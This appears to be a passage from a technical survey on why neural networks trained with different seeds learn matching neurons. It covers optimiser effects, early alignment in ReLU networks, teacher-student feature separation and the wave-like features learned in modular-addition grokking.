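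They first replaced the normalisation with one that treats all directions alike, but the outliers remained. They then rotated the trained model's hidden state and adjusted its matrices to match. The loss barely changed, so rounding errors did not seem to matter either.

They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the hidden state and the layers that use it. These models performed as well as the original. When all layers shared one rotation, the outliers disappeared from the hidden state but appeared in the rotated coordinates the layers used. When each layer had its own rotation, the outliers almost vanished. Alignment with the axes was therefore a side effect of training that the model did not need to perform well. Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam caused the alignment but did not test this directly.

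Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, compared Adam with SGD with momentum on a model of 12 million parameters trained on children's stories. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients but treats all directions alike. The SGD run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers, at least in a small model, but Caples and Neuhaus leave open how it aligns features with the axes.

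These experiments looked for extreme values in hidden-state coordinates. They did not measure MLP neurons or check whether the outlier coordinates responded to the same things in separately trained models. An optimiser can align activations with the axes without producing shared units.

Adam is also not necessary for recognisable single units. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) points to the striped edge-detecting filters in AlexNet, which resemble the responses of neurons in the visual cortex. AlexNet is an image classifier trained with SGD and momentum in 2012, two years before Adam was published. To find out how much Adam contributes to universal neurons, one could train the same language models with each optimiser and compare their numbers of mutual best matches at equal loss.

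### Why the activation function matters

MLP neurons can't be rotated freely because they come after an activation function. If a layer's values before ReLU are $(1, -1)$, ReLU turns them into $(1, 0)$. Rotating the original values clockwise by 45 degrees gives $(0, -1.41)$, which ReLU turns into $(0, 0)$, and the next layer can't recover $(1, 0)$ from that. A ReLU neuron can still be multiplied by a positive number, because the next matrix can undo the scaling.

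The entropic force therefore has less to select in a ReLU layer. It can still rescale a neuron by shrinking its incoming weights and increasing its outgoing weights, and Ziyin and colleagues show that this balances the gradients of the two sets of weights. But rescaling doesn't affect whether two neurons match, because correlation ignores scale. Ziyin and colleagues' balance equations for whole matrices apply to pairs of matrices that a transformer multiplies with no activation function between them, such as the query and key matrices of attention.

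*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* hypothesizes that aligning features with neurons improves performance when activation functions break the rotational symmetry. Artificial networks, like brains, have neurons that respond selectively to particular classes of object. In brains, neurons that respond to faces or food might reflect the importance of these things to people, but faces and food have no such importance for artificial networks.

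Yamins and Nayebi call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant, turns the values before the activation function in one network into those in the other. The layers are strongly aligned if each neuron in one corresponds to a single neuron in the other, apart from its scale. They prove that weak alignment at two consecutive layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, provided that the network uses all the neurons in that layer.

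The proof for ReLU relies on where each neuron switches on. As the value $z_j$ before ReLU crosses zero, the neuron's output changes from flat to sloping, which puts a bend in the values that the next layer receives. If the hidden values in networks A and B pass through ReLU, network A's next layer has bends where $x_1 = 0$ and where $x_2 = 0$, while network B's has bends where $x_1 = x_2$ and where $x_1 = -x_2$. A linear map can rescale or combine the next layer's values, but it can't move a bend. The two networks therefore match up to a rotation at the first layer but can't match linearly at the next. If two networks do match linearly at both layers, their bends must coincide, and so must their neurons.

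The network uses a ReLU neuron in this sense if the neuron switches on and off within the data and the next layer has a nonzero weight for it. Let $m(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest number of used neurons with which a network of this architecture can reach a loss of $\varepsilon$. In a layer of $d$ neurons, the matched share is then at least

$$\frac{m(\varepsilon)}{d}.$$

If the task requires at least 300 used neurons in a layer of 1,000, at least 30% of the neurons match. Harder tasks require more neurons, so more must match. Approximate versions of the theorem show that many neurons still approximately match when the networks depart slightly from weak alignment.

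This is the closest existing link between shared representations and shared neurons, but it assumes an agreement between networks that training would have to produce. Yamins and Nayebi derive that agreement from a further theorem, under which two networks that agree up to a linear map at the final layer also agree in this way at every earlier layer. The theorem applies only to sufficiently minimal networks, which have few or no neurons beyond those the task requires. Large language models are unlikely to be minimal, since Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates among universal neurons. The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent finds minimal solutions.

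The small share of universal neurons in GPT-2 suggests that its layers as a whole don't satisfy these assumptions. The layers might satisfy them approximately for some features, such as the most important ones. If so, one could try to derive the scaling law from how $m(\varepsilon)$ grows as larger networks reach lower loss. That would require proving that training makes the networks agree on those features at consecutive layers, and estimating how many neurons those features need.

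A more direct approach follows individual neurons through training without first establishing that whole layers agree. In the theorem of Abedsoltan and colleagues, ReLU neurons turn towards separate clusters under ordinary gradient flow, which treats all directions in parameter space alike. Only the activation function singles out individual neurons in this setting, so they can specialise without Adam or a special penalty.

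## How gradient descent settles neurons on the same directions in small networks

In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, we can derive from the update rule why different seeds produce matching neurons. If the initial weights are very small, each neuron turns towards one of a few directions that depend on the data before it grows large enough to affect the output. Networks with different seeds therefore end up with neurons pointing in the same directions. But such a direction can be a mixture of several features, and in some settings neurons settle on single features only later in training.

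### Neurons turn before they grow

The network computes

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x),$$

where $w_j$ contains the input weights of neuron $j$ and $a_j$ is its output weight. The loss is half the sum of squared errors over the examples $(x_k, y_k)$. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt} = a_j D(w_j), \qquad \frac{da_j}{dt} = w_j\cdot D(w_j), \qquad D(w) = \sum_{k:\,w\cdot x_k>0}\big(y_k-f(x_k)\big)\,x_k.$$

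The vector $D(w)$ is the sum of the inputs that activate the neuron, each multiplied by the network's current error on it. Neurons that are active on the same inputs have the same $D$.

Suppose that the initial weights have a small size $\lambda$. The output is then of order $\lambda^2$, so the error on each example is almost exactly the target $y_k$. While this lasts, $D$ depends only on the data and on which inputs activate the neuron:

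$$D(w) \approx \sum_{k:\,w\cdot x_k>0} y_k x_k.$$

Now write $w$ as a length $r$ times a direction $u$. As in linear networks, $a^2-|w|^2$ never changes, so if $|a|$ and $|w|$ start equal they stay equal, and $a$ keeps its sign $s$. This gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = s\,\big[D-(D\cdot u)\,u\big], \qquad \frac{1}{r}\frac{dr}{dt} = s\,D\cdot u.$$

A neuron with a positive output weight turns towards $D$, and one with a negative output weight turns away from it. Neurons turn at a speed that doesn't depend on $\lambda$, but they take a time of about $\ln(1/\lambda)/|D|$ to grow to full size. If $|D|=2$, a neuron that starts 60 degrees away from $D$ is within 9 degrees after one unit of time and about 1 degree after two, but growing to full size from a length of one millionth takes about seven units.

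This first phase is called early alignment, and the gathering of many neurons on a few directions is called condensation. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) gave the argument above for general data in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*.

### An example with two inputs

Let the data consist of the input $(1,0)$ with target 2 and the input $(0,1)$ with target 1. If initial directions are uniformly random and half the output weights are positive, the neurons divide up as follows:

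| Output weight | Inputs that activate the neuron at the start | $D$ | Where the neuron ends up | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | both | $(2,1)$ | along $(2,1)$ | 1/8 |
| Positive | $(1,0)$ only | $(2,0)$ | along $(1,0)$ | 1/8 |
| Positive | $(0,1)$ only | $(0,1)$ | along $(0,1)$ | 1/8 |
| Positive | neither | $(0,0)$ | inactive, does not move | 1/8 |
| Negative | any | varies | inactive | 1/2 |

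Neurons with negative output weights turn away from the inputs until no input activates them. The seed changes which neurons take which direction, but not the directions themselves. With 40 neurons, the chance that none ends up along $(2,1)$ is about 0.5%.

*Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) reports a similar outcome in a simulation with 50 neurons and two-dimensional inputs. Each neuron either lined up with one of two directions or became inactive. The loss then fell in two sharp steps as the aligned neurons grew.

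In our example, the neurons along $(2,1)$ grow fastest, at a rate of $|D|\approx 2.24$, compared with 2 and 1 for the other two groups. They can also fit both targets by themselves. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, they therefore remove all the error while the other neurons are still negligible, and those neurons then stop growing. But even with $\lambda$ at one millionth, the neurons along $(1,0)$ would reach about a quarter of the leading group's size before the error disappeared. All three groups can count as universal whatever their size, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

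*Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) describes the whole course of training for inputs at right angles to one another. It proves that gradient flow starting from small weights moves from one saddle point to another before reaching zero loss. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss can still fall in some directions.

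The example also shows that neurons can match across networks without being selective. If we treat each input as a feature, a neuron pointing along $(2,1)$ is polysemantic, yet it has a perfect match in every other network. The universal neurons in large models are unusually selective, so this kind of early alignment would explain only part of what we observe.

The number of directions that survive changes when the angle between the inputs crosses 90 degrees. If the angle is slightly smaller, a neuron that is active on only one input becomes active on the other as it turns and joins the neurons that respond to both, so all three groups merge into one. If the angle is slightly larger, all three groups remain. The clusters in the theorem of Abedsoltan and colleagues are arranged so that each stable direction belongs to a single cluster, which is why early alignment is enough to produce specialised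 neurons there.

### How many directions the data allow

Maennel and colleagues' argument works for any number of inputs because $D$ changes only when a neuron becomes active or inactive on some input. With $K$ inputs, there are at most $3^K$ activation patterns, and if the inputs have $d$ dimensions, the number of patterns grows no faster than $K^d$. Each pattern has at most one direction on which neurons can settle. In the limit of small initial weights, a network of any width therefore learns one function from a finite set that depends only on the data.

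In one experiment, Maennel and colleagues trained 200 neurons to fit five points in a zigzag. The network usually joined the points with straight lines when the initial weights were small, but fitted an irregular curve when they were larger. The neurons also used far fewer directions than the bound allows. Part of the proof is informal, and the authors call it a "physicist's proof".

Boursier and Flammarion (2024) prove in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* that alignment happens whenever the scale of the initial weights, $\lambda$, is below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the number of neurons. Their main theorem assumes that $u\cdot D(u)$, the function neurons climb or descend as they turn, has no saddle points. They don't know how the threshold depends on the number of examples or the input dimension, so we can't use the theorem to check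 whether a given practical network starts from small enough weights.

The networks that Dravid and colleagues compared often differed in training data as well as seed. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) shows why different data need not prevent neurons from agreeing. As the number of examples grows, every direction on which neurons can settle comes close to one that the underlying distribution determines. Two large samples from the same distribution therefore lead neurons to nearly the same set of directions.

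Sometimes this set of directions is very small. If the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction and the target is $v\cdot x$, then the average of $y\,x$ over the half of the inputs that activate a neuron is proportional to $v$, whichever half it is. Every neuron therefore turns towards $v$ if its output weight is positive and towards $-v$ if it is negative. At the other extreme, $n$ inputs at right angles to each other allow on the order of $2^n$ directions. Boursier and Flammarion conjecture that there are only a few directions whenever a small network generated the targets.

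A network can fail to learn its task when its neurons have few directions to settle on. In *Early Alignment*, Boursier and Flammarion use three inputs close to $(-1,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, with targets close to 1, 0 and 1. The second coordinate acts as a bias, so the targets form a V over the first coordinate, which two neurons can fit. But neurons can settle only on a direction close to $(0,1)$, where they are active on all three inputs. The network is then linear on these inputs and ends up predicting about $2/3$ for each. This happens at any width, even in the limit of infinitely many neurons.

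The failure can also be useful when the data are noisy. Boursier and Flammarion show in *Simplicity Bias* that, with enough examples of noisy data that follow a linear trend, a network of any width learns approximately the best linear fit instead of fitting the noise. In their experiments, the groups of neurons that formed early mostly stayed together for the rest of training.

These results limit what early alignment can contribute to the scaling law. If the data determine the directions, the number of shared directions stays fixed as the network widens (a scaling exponent of 0), while the number of neurons on them grows in proportion to width (an exponent of 1). Mutual matching would pair only some of these duplicates, but if it pairs a constant fraction, the exponent is still 1. To get an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7, a derivation needs another quantity that changes with size, such as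 the number of features a network learns.

### From a shared average to separate features

*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows neurons beyond the alignment phase in a teacher-student model. The teacher computes $\text{ReLU}(v_1\cdot x)+\text{ReLU}(v_2\cdot x)$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ have length 1 and are at most 90 degrees apart. The student has the same form, with trainable weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Training follows gradient flow on the loss averaged over the whole Gaussian input distribution.

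While the student neurons are small, each turns towards the direction that correlates best with the teacher's output. Li and colleagues prove that this direction is halfway between $v_1$ and $v_2$. With more than two teacher neurons at equal angles of up to 90 degrees, it is the average of all their directions. Early alignment therefore gives every student neuron the same mixture of features.

Both student neurons then grow along the bisector until they are near a saddle point. If the teacher neurons are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, each student neuron is then at about $(0.53,\ 0.53)$. The loss is already 87% lower than at the start, although neither neuron has aligned with a single feature.

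The student neurons separate because of inputs that are nearly perpendicular to the bisector. On these inputs one teacher neuron is usually active, while both student neurons output almost nothing. If one student neuron tilts towards $v_1$ and the other tilts equally far towards $v_2$, their combined output stays the same on inputs that clearly activate both, but rises on the nearly perpendicular inputs, so the error falls. The student neurons can also tilt apart in a direction unrelated to the teacher, but this reduces the error less.

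When the teacher neurons are at right angles, the useful difference between the student neurons grows as $e^{0.60t}$ near the saddle, while differences in unrelated directions grow as $e^{0.30t}$. A useful difference of one ten-thousandth therefore takes about 15 units of time to become large. The loss hardly changes for most of this period, so the training curve shows a plateau. In simulations, Li and colleagues found that the time to leave the saddle increased by roughly $\tfrac12\ln d$ with the input dimension $d$, as their theory predicts. Going from 100 to 10,000 dimensions would add about 2.3 units to that time.

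From almost every starting point, one student neuron ends up exactly at $v_1$ and the other at $v_2$, with the assignment made at random. Two networks with different seeds therefore learn the same two neurons, possibly in a different order. A derivation of universality for single neurons requires this kind of result.

We can also calculate how the neurons of two such networks would correlate at each stage, again with the teacher neurons at right angles:

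| Stage of the two networks | Correlation with the best match | Correlation with the other neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the saddle | 1 | 1 |
| One at the saddle, one finished | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Both finished | 1 | 0 |

Agreement is perfect at the saddle, falls if one network separates its features before the other, and then becomes perfect again. Agreement between the predictions of language models with different seeds goes through a similar sequence, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same. The table shows that neurons can match during training because they share an average rather than a feature, so a count of matching neurons should be reported with a measure of selectivity.

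Li and colleagues trace this sequence to 1995 work by the physicists Saad and Solla on soft committee machines, two-layer networks that add up the outputs of their hidden neurons with equal weight. Training in these networks also plateaus before the neurons specialise. For ReLU networks, the 2026 analysis adds a complete list of the points where training could stall with both student neurons nonzero, and a proof that all of them except the correct solutions are saddles.

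The proof covers only two student neurons and two equally important teacher neurons, and it assumes unlimited data. Its estimate of the escape time requires favourable starting weights, which occur with constant probability but not with probability close to one. Features of unequal importance would change both the first direction and the order of separation, which matter for a scaling law.

### How an unused neuron can learn a new feature

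Nandan and colleagues found that most universal neurons in GPT-2 persist while their number continues to grow. To explain this, a theory has to show how a network can learn a feature without disturbing the neurons it already has.

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a simple case where a teacher has $m+1$ neurons and the student already has an exact copy of $m$ of them. The student's remaining neuron is unused, with very small weights in a random direction. Training then continues on data from the full teacher.

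The output weights learn so much faster than the hidden weights that they are always optimal. Each hidden neuron then keeps its length and only turns, at a speed proportional to $1/|w|^2$. For the same gradient with respect to direction, a neuron of length 0.01 turns 10,000 times as fast as a neuron of length 1, because its large output weight, which compensates for its small size, amplifies its gradient. In the limit of zero length, the small neuron turns towards the missing feature while the others stay still.

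Boursier and Flammarion prove that this succeeds with high probability if the teacher neurons are at right angles to each other, $m$ is large enough and the input dimension is at least of order $m^2$. Otherwise the new neuron may start too close to the existing ones and settle in the wrong place. The number of examples needed is proportional to the input dimension and doesn't depend on $m$. Learning all the neurons from scratch would take at least about $m$ times as many.

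They also ran experiments with 20 existing neurons, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples, using random teacher neurons that were not exactly at right angles. When the output layer learned much faster than the other layers, the existing features hardly changed. When all layers learned at the same rate, the network also reached nearly zero training loss, but it distorted the existing features and made larger errors on new data.

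The result suggests that universal neurons might persist partly because existing neurons already have large weights, so a small unused neuron can respond to the remaining error before the existing ones move far. The authors note that training tends to shrink unused neurons, as does weight decay, so a partly trained network may well contain small unused neurons. However, the experiments show that the output layer's learning rate matters, and ordinary training doesn't usually set it much higher than the hidden layer's. Some of the distortion at equal rates may also come from overfitting, since the network had about 10,500 hidden weights and only 4,000 examples.

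In the analysis, the network also has a free neuron for its new feature. In the capacity-allocation model, features outnumber neurons, so a new feature would eventually have to share a neuron or displace an older feature. Neither this result nor that of Li and colleagues covers such competition.

### Deeper networks and more realistic inputs

Nobody has a general theory of early alignment in deeper networks. *Compressive Sensing*, an overview from August 2026, describes extensions beyond two layers as "widely open". However, in *Early Alignment*, Boursier and Flammarion cite a 2024 analysis by Kumar and Haupt that covers more general architectures, provided gradient flow has a unique solution. They also cite experiments that observed alignment in more complex networks and on real data. Maennel and colleagues saw deep networks learn the same simple functions as shallow ones, but their analysis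 covers only networks with one hidden layer.

Deeper networks are harder to analyze because the inputs to a hidden layer are no longer fixed. In a transformer, an MLP neuron receives a hidden state $h$ that depends on earlier layers, and its error signal depends on later ones. These layers start out random and change during training, so the directions neurons turn towards also change and may differ between seeds.

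Agreement up to a rotation, which the linear theories can derive, would remove part of this difficulty. Suppose that two networks have hidden states $h$ and $Qh$, where $Q$ is a rotation, and that their error signals are the same. Then $D$ in the second network is $Q$ times $D$ in the first. A neuron that lines up with it responds to a new input in proportion to

$$(QD)\cdot(Qh) = D\cdot h,$$

so the two neurons match exactly. If the hidden states differed by a stretch as well, the neurons would generally respond differently. A derivation could therefore try to establish agreement up to a rotation in one layer and use early alignment to get matching neurons in the next. It would still have to show that the error signals agree, and that the hidden states settle before the neurons do.

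Realistic training may also start from weights that are too large. At a large enough scale, a network can fit its data while its weights barely change, which is known as lazy training. Each neuron then keeps roughly its random initial direction, so we shouldn't expect neurons from different seeds to match. Between these extremes, theory is only an approximate guide. Maennel and colleagues imitated very small initial weights by adding neurons one at a time to a network that classified handwritten digits. This worked about as well as ordinary training with many training examples, but there was a clear gap with few.

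The inputs in these proofs are also simple. In most complete analyses of training, the data give neurons only one or two directions to settle on. One exception uses XOR data, where the target depends on whether two input coordinates have the same sign, and neurons can settle on four directions. None of the proofs discussed here covers inputs with the spatial structure of images, so they don't explain why vision models develop neurons that respond to a small patch, such as edge detectors. For natural data, we don't know how many stable directions there are or how their number depends on the frequency of features.

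## Modular arithmetic, where the learned features can be derived

In teacher-student theory, researchers choose the features that the student has to find. In modular addition, the features a network learns follow from the task, and several theories derive them. The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and has to output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. For example, if $p=5$, the correct output for 3 and 4 is 2, because 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. Researchers typically train the network on some of the $p^2$ possible pairs and test it on the rest.

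Training often shows grokking, in which the network gets all the training pairs right while failing on most of the others, and generalises only much later. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network on 75% of the pairs modulo 23. At first it could answer the training pairs and their mirror images (such as $4+3$ after seeing $3+4$) but no other test pairs. The test loss then fell sharply until about step 10,000, after which test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%.

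### Why the neurons become waves

A hidden neuron has a separate weight $u_a$ for each value of the first number, $v_b$ for each value of the second, and $w_c$ for each possible answer. After training, these weights follow cosine waves:

$$u_a = \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k a}{p}+\varphi\right), \quad v_b = \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k b}{p}+\varphi'\right), \quad w_c = \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k c}{p}+\varphi+\varphi'\right).$$

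Each neuron has a single frequency $k$, and for odd $p$ there are $(p-1)/2$ frequencies to choose from.

Suppose that the neuron squares its input, which makes the algebra easier than ReLU. Then $(u_a+v_b)^2$ contains the product $2u_av_b$, which contains a wave in $a+b$. Multiplying this by $w_c$ gives a term proportional to $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer. The other terms depend on the phases $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$, so neurons with the same frequency and suitably different phases can cancel them. For $3+4$ modulo 5, this leaves:

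| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads by only 0.69. With both, it leads by 2.5.

### Tian's derivation from gradient descent

In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) derives the waves for a network with one hidden layer trained with squared-error loss. He divides training into three stages.

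In the first, the output layer fits the training data using random hidden neurons, which barely change. If the fit became perfect, the hidden layer would receive no gradient and would stay random. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit. Once the output layer has settled, the signal reaching the hidden activations is approximately

$$G \approx \frac{\lambda}{(c_1N+\lambda)(c_2n+\lambda)}\,\tilde Y\tilde Y^\top F,$$

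where $\lambda$ is the weight decay, $N$ the number of neurons, $n$ the number of examples, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. $F$ has one column of activations per neuron, and $\tilde Y$ contains the correct answers with their averages subtracted. Each column of $G$ depends only on the activations of its own neuron, so the neurons learn independently. The same happens in early alignment, but there it is because the network's output is still close to zero.

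In the second stage, each neuron climbs an energy function:

$$E(w) = \frac12\sum_c\Big[\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(\sigma(w\cdot x_i)-\bar\sigma\big)\Big]^2.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, $\bar\sigma$ is the neuron's average activation, and the inner sum covers the examples with answer $c$. The energy is high if the neuron's total activation differs a lot between answers.

We can work out the maxima of the energy when the data include every pair. A linear neuron has zero energy, because each value of $a$ and each value of $b$ occurs exactly once among the pairs with a given answer, so its total is the same for every answer. Squaring adds a term $2\sum_a u_a v_{c-a}$, which varies with $c$. If frequency $k$ accounts for a share $s_k$ of the squared length of both $u$ and $v$, the energy is proportional to $\sum_k s_k^2$, so it is highest when the neuron uses a single frequency. Modulo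 5, a neuron that divides its weights evenly between the two frequencies has half the energy of one that uses a single frequency.

Tian proves that, for odd $p$ and weights of fixed length, the single-frequency waves are the only local maxima of the energy and all have the same height. Shifting a wave's phase doesn't change its energy. The features come from the data and the gradient, but the energy doesn't favour any particular frequency or phase.

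The third stage begins when the neurons have learned enough to affect one another. Those with similar activations then repel each other. If the network has learned only some of the frequencies, the energy function changes until its only maxima are at the missing ones. Tian shows that $2(p-1)$ neurons can be enough for an exact solution if the weights are allowed to be complex numbers. For $p=71$ this is 140 neurons, compared with 5,041 if each neuron memorised one pair.

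### How much data a feature needs

With fewer examples, the energy function changes shape and the waves may no longer be maxima. Tian proves that a random sample of about

$$n \gtrsim d^2\,p\,\log(p/\delta)$$

pairs preserves them with probability at least $1-\delta$. The dimension $d$ is 1 for the waves in modular addition. It can be higher in related tasks, such as combining two rearrangements of a set of objects, where a four-dimensional feature would need 16 times as many examples as a one-dimensional one.

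The required share of all pairs therefore falls roughly as $(\log p)/p$. Going from $p=71$ to $p=127$ reduces it by about a third. In Tian's experiments, the boundary between memorising and generalising followed this prediction closely. But this law describes how much data is needed, not how the number of universal neurons changes with network size. Modular addition has a fixed number of equally strong features, so a larger network can't keep finding rarer ones.

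### Weight decay, learning rate and optimiser

In the formula for $G$, a small weight decay acts as a learning rate for the hidden layer. Tian trained networks of 2,048 neurons on 40% of the pairs modulo 71. The networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay. But weight decay isn't always necessary, because the hidden layer also receives a useful gradient before the output layer has finished fitting. Small initial output weights or a large initial learning rate can make this early gradient strong enough. The later gradient in the formula shrinks as $N$ grows, so making a network very wide without changing anything else can slow or stop feature learning.

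When data are scarce, the learning rate can determine which features a network learns. Networks trained with Adam on 20% of the pairs modulo 127 learned waves at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but at 0.005 they learned memorising neurons with much higher energy. The networks trained at the two smaller rates generalised only because small steps kept them near a lower maximum of the energy. A theory that assumed training finds the highest energy would predict the wrong neurons for those networks.

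The optimiser can affect how many neurons learn the same feature. Muon, a recent optimiser, rescales the gradient matrix so that its strong and weak directions contribute equally. If each neuron independently picks one of 35 equally likely frequencies, it takes 145 neurons on average to cover all of them. In a simplified model of training, Tian calculates that Muon reduces a requirement of $T_0$ neurons for $L$ features to

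$$2^{-q}\,T_0+(1-2^{-q})\,L,$$

where $q>1$ describes how the initial weights are distributed. For $q=2$, the 145 neurons become about 63.

The same model comes closer to the scaling law when features differ in strength. Without Muon, a neuron learns a feature of strength $\mu$ with probability proportional to $\mu^q$. Tian doesn't pursue this, but if strength falls with rank as $r^{-s}$ and $qs>1$, then the number of distinct features that $N$ neurons cover grows as $N^{1/(qs)}$, a sublinear power law. However, most neurons would be duplicates that learn the strongest features, so the number of matched neurons could still grow in proportion to $N$, as with early alignment. The exponent also depends on the distribution of initial weights, which Tian assumes rather than measures.

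Tian's energy function applies to any data, but his list of its maxima requires the symmetry of tasks like modular addition. His analysis also leaves out how long the transitions between stages take, and his extension to deeper networks is only a sketch. He says language models helped produce the proofs, often making subtle errors that he corrected, so anyone who builds on the theorems should check them carefully.

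### The same neurons from the final solution

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derive the waves without following training. A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all input pairs, between its output for the right answer and its highest output for a wrong one. Earlier work showed that, as weight decay goes to zero, the best solution to the regularised problem has the largest margin possible for weights of a given total size.

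Morwani and colleagues prove that, with squared activations and at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, every active neuron in a maximum-margin network is a single-frequency wave whose output phase is the sum of its two input phases. They also prove that every frequency appears in at least one neuron of such a network. The first step of the proof resembles Tian's. A neuron's average contribution to the gap is a sum over frequencies, and each term is a product of three weights. If frequency $k$ has a share $s_k$ of the neuron's squared length, the most it can contribute is proportional to $s_k^{3/2}$. If a neuron with one frequency can contribute at most 1, then on the same scale a neuron split equally between two frequencies can contribute at most $2\times 0.5^{3/2}\approx 0.71$.

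The table for $3+4$ shows why the network as a whole uses every frequency. One frequency alone gives a lead of 0.69, but two together give 2.5, or 1.25 per frequency.

This result describes the best possible solution but doesn't show that gradient descent reaches it. Morwani and colleagues' trained networks did approach the predicted margin, but with a special penalty on the cubed length of each neuron's weight vector. With ReLU and ordinary weight decay, the main frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the sum of a neuron's squared input weights. Tian's theory complements this one by explaining how a single neuron can find a wave, while Morwani and colleagues explain why the finished network should consist of such waves. Neither theory favors a particular phase.

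### How weight decay continues to drive learning

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, study the delay through the neural tangent kernel, which measures how easily small changes to the weights can change the network's outputs. Let $\Lambda$ be the strength of the kernel in the direction of one wave. For a network with one hidden layer, they show that weight decay leaves a fraction

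$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda+2\lambda}$$

of that part of the target unlearned while the kernel stays fixed. If $\lambda=0.01$, this is 2% for a strong direction with $\Lambda=1$ and 67% for a weak one with $\Lambda=0.01$. The network can already choose the right answer for every training pair while these errors remain.

The remaining error then changes the kernel. If $y>0$ is the size of the target in this direction,

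$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt} \approx 2\lambda\left(\frac{\kappa y}{\Lambda+2\lambda}-\Lambda\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is the strength of the coupling between the error and the kernel. The first term strengthens useful directions and the second weakens all of them. Because the whole expression is proportional to $\lambda$, the delay should be inversely proportional to weight decay times learning rate. Pracher and colleagues found this scaling in a grid of 84 by 90 training settings, and also in a small transformer that doesn't satisfy all their assumptions.

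They assume that $\kappa$ is positive and roughly constant, and that each wave evolves almost independently of the others. They also point out that some linear models with fixed features have the same delay, so its length can't prove that a network is learning features. The kernel adds up contributions from all the weights, so it can show that a network has learned a wave but not which neurons respond to it.

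He and colleagues observed that every frequency in a neuron grows during memorisation, but at different rates. Weight decay then removes the weaker frequencies while the strongest continues to grow, leaving the neuron close to a pure wave.

### The same family, but not the same neurons

These theories predict that different seeds produce neurons of the same form. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish this weak universality, in which networks follow common principles but implement them with somewhat arbitrary features, from strong universality, in which networks learn the same features.

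Chughtai and colleagues studied modular addition and other tasks that combine the elements of a mathematical group. Their networks consistently used features from a family that the researchers could describe completely, but the choice of features varied. For one task, they trained networks with 50 seeds to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Most networks relied on two features, often a one-dimensional one and a four-dimensional one, but others learned a different selection or a different number. The networks consistently learned the one-dimensional feature first. This fits Tian's result that lower-dimensional features need less data, although his theorem doesn't predict when networks learn them.

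For modular addition, He and colleagues attribute the frequency each neuron learns to its initial weights. When these weights are small, the frequencies in each neuron grow separately. A frequency grows faster if it starts out larger and if its input and output phases are closer to the required relationship. A small initial lead is enough for one frequency to dominate, because each frequency contributes through a product of three weights, which makes its growth rate roughly proportional to the square of its current size. If two well-aligned frequencies start at 0.011 and 0.010 and grow at this rate, the second has reached only about 0.1 when the first reaches 1.

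The chance that two networks share a frequency depends on how many each learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks with one hidden layer and fixed input codes learn all of them. With trainable input codes or more layers, the number grows only as the logarithm of $p$, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. There are 56 frequencies modulo 113. If two networks each learn a random five, there is a 61% chance that they share none.

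Researchers have also disagreed about whether these networks use the same algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms. The "clock" places both numbers on a circle and adds their angles, while the "pizza" averages their positions and works with the resulting point inside the circle. Stander and colleagues (2024) rejected the algorithm Chughtai and colleagues had proposed for permutations and found that the networks instead sort the possibilities into sets.

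McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks follow a single, more abstract procedure, in which each neuron narrows the answer down to a set of similar candidates. To compare neurons, they relabel the numbers so that every wave has frequency 1. Modulo 5, for example, replacing each $a$ with $2a$ turns a wave of frequency 1 into one of frequency 2. The relabeling shows what the neurons have in common, but it changes which inputs correspond from one neuron to another.

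A matching procedure for universal neurons compares responses to the same inputs. Over the inputs 0 to 4, the two waves are:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Frequency 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

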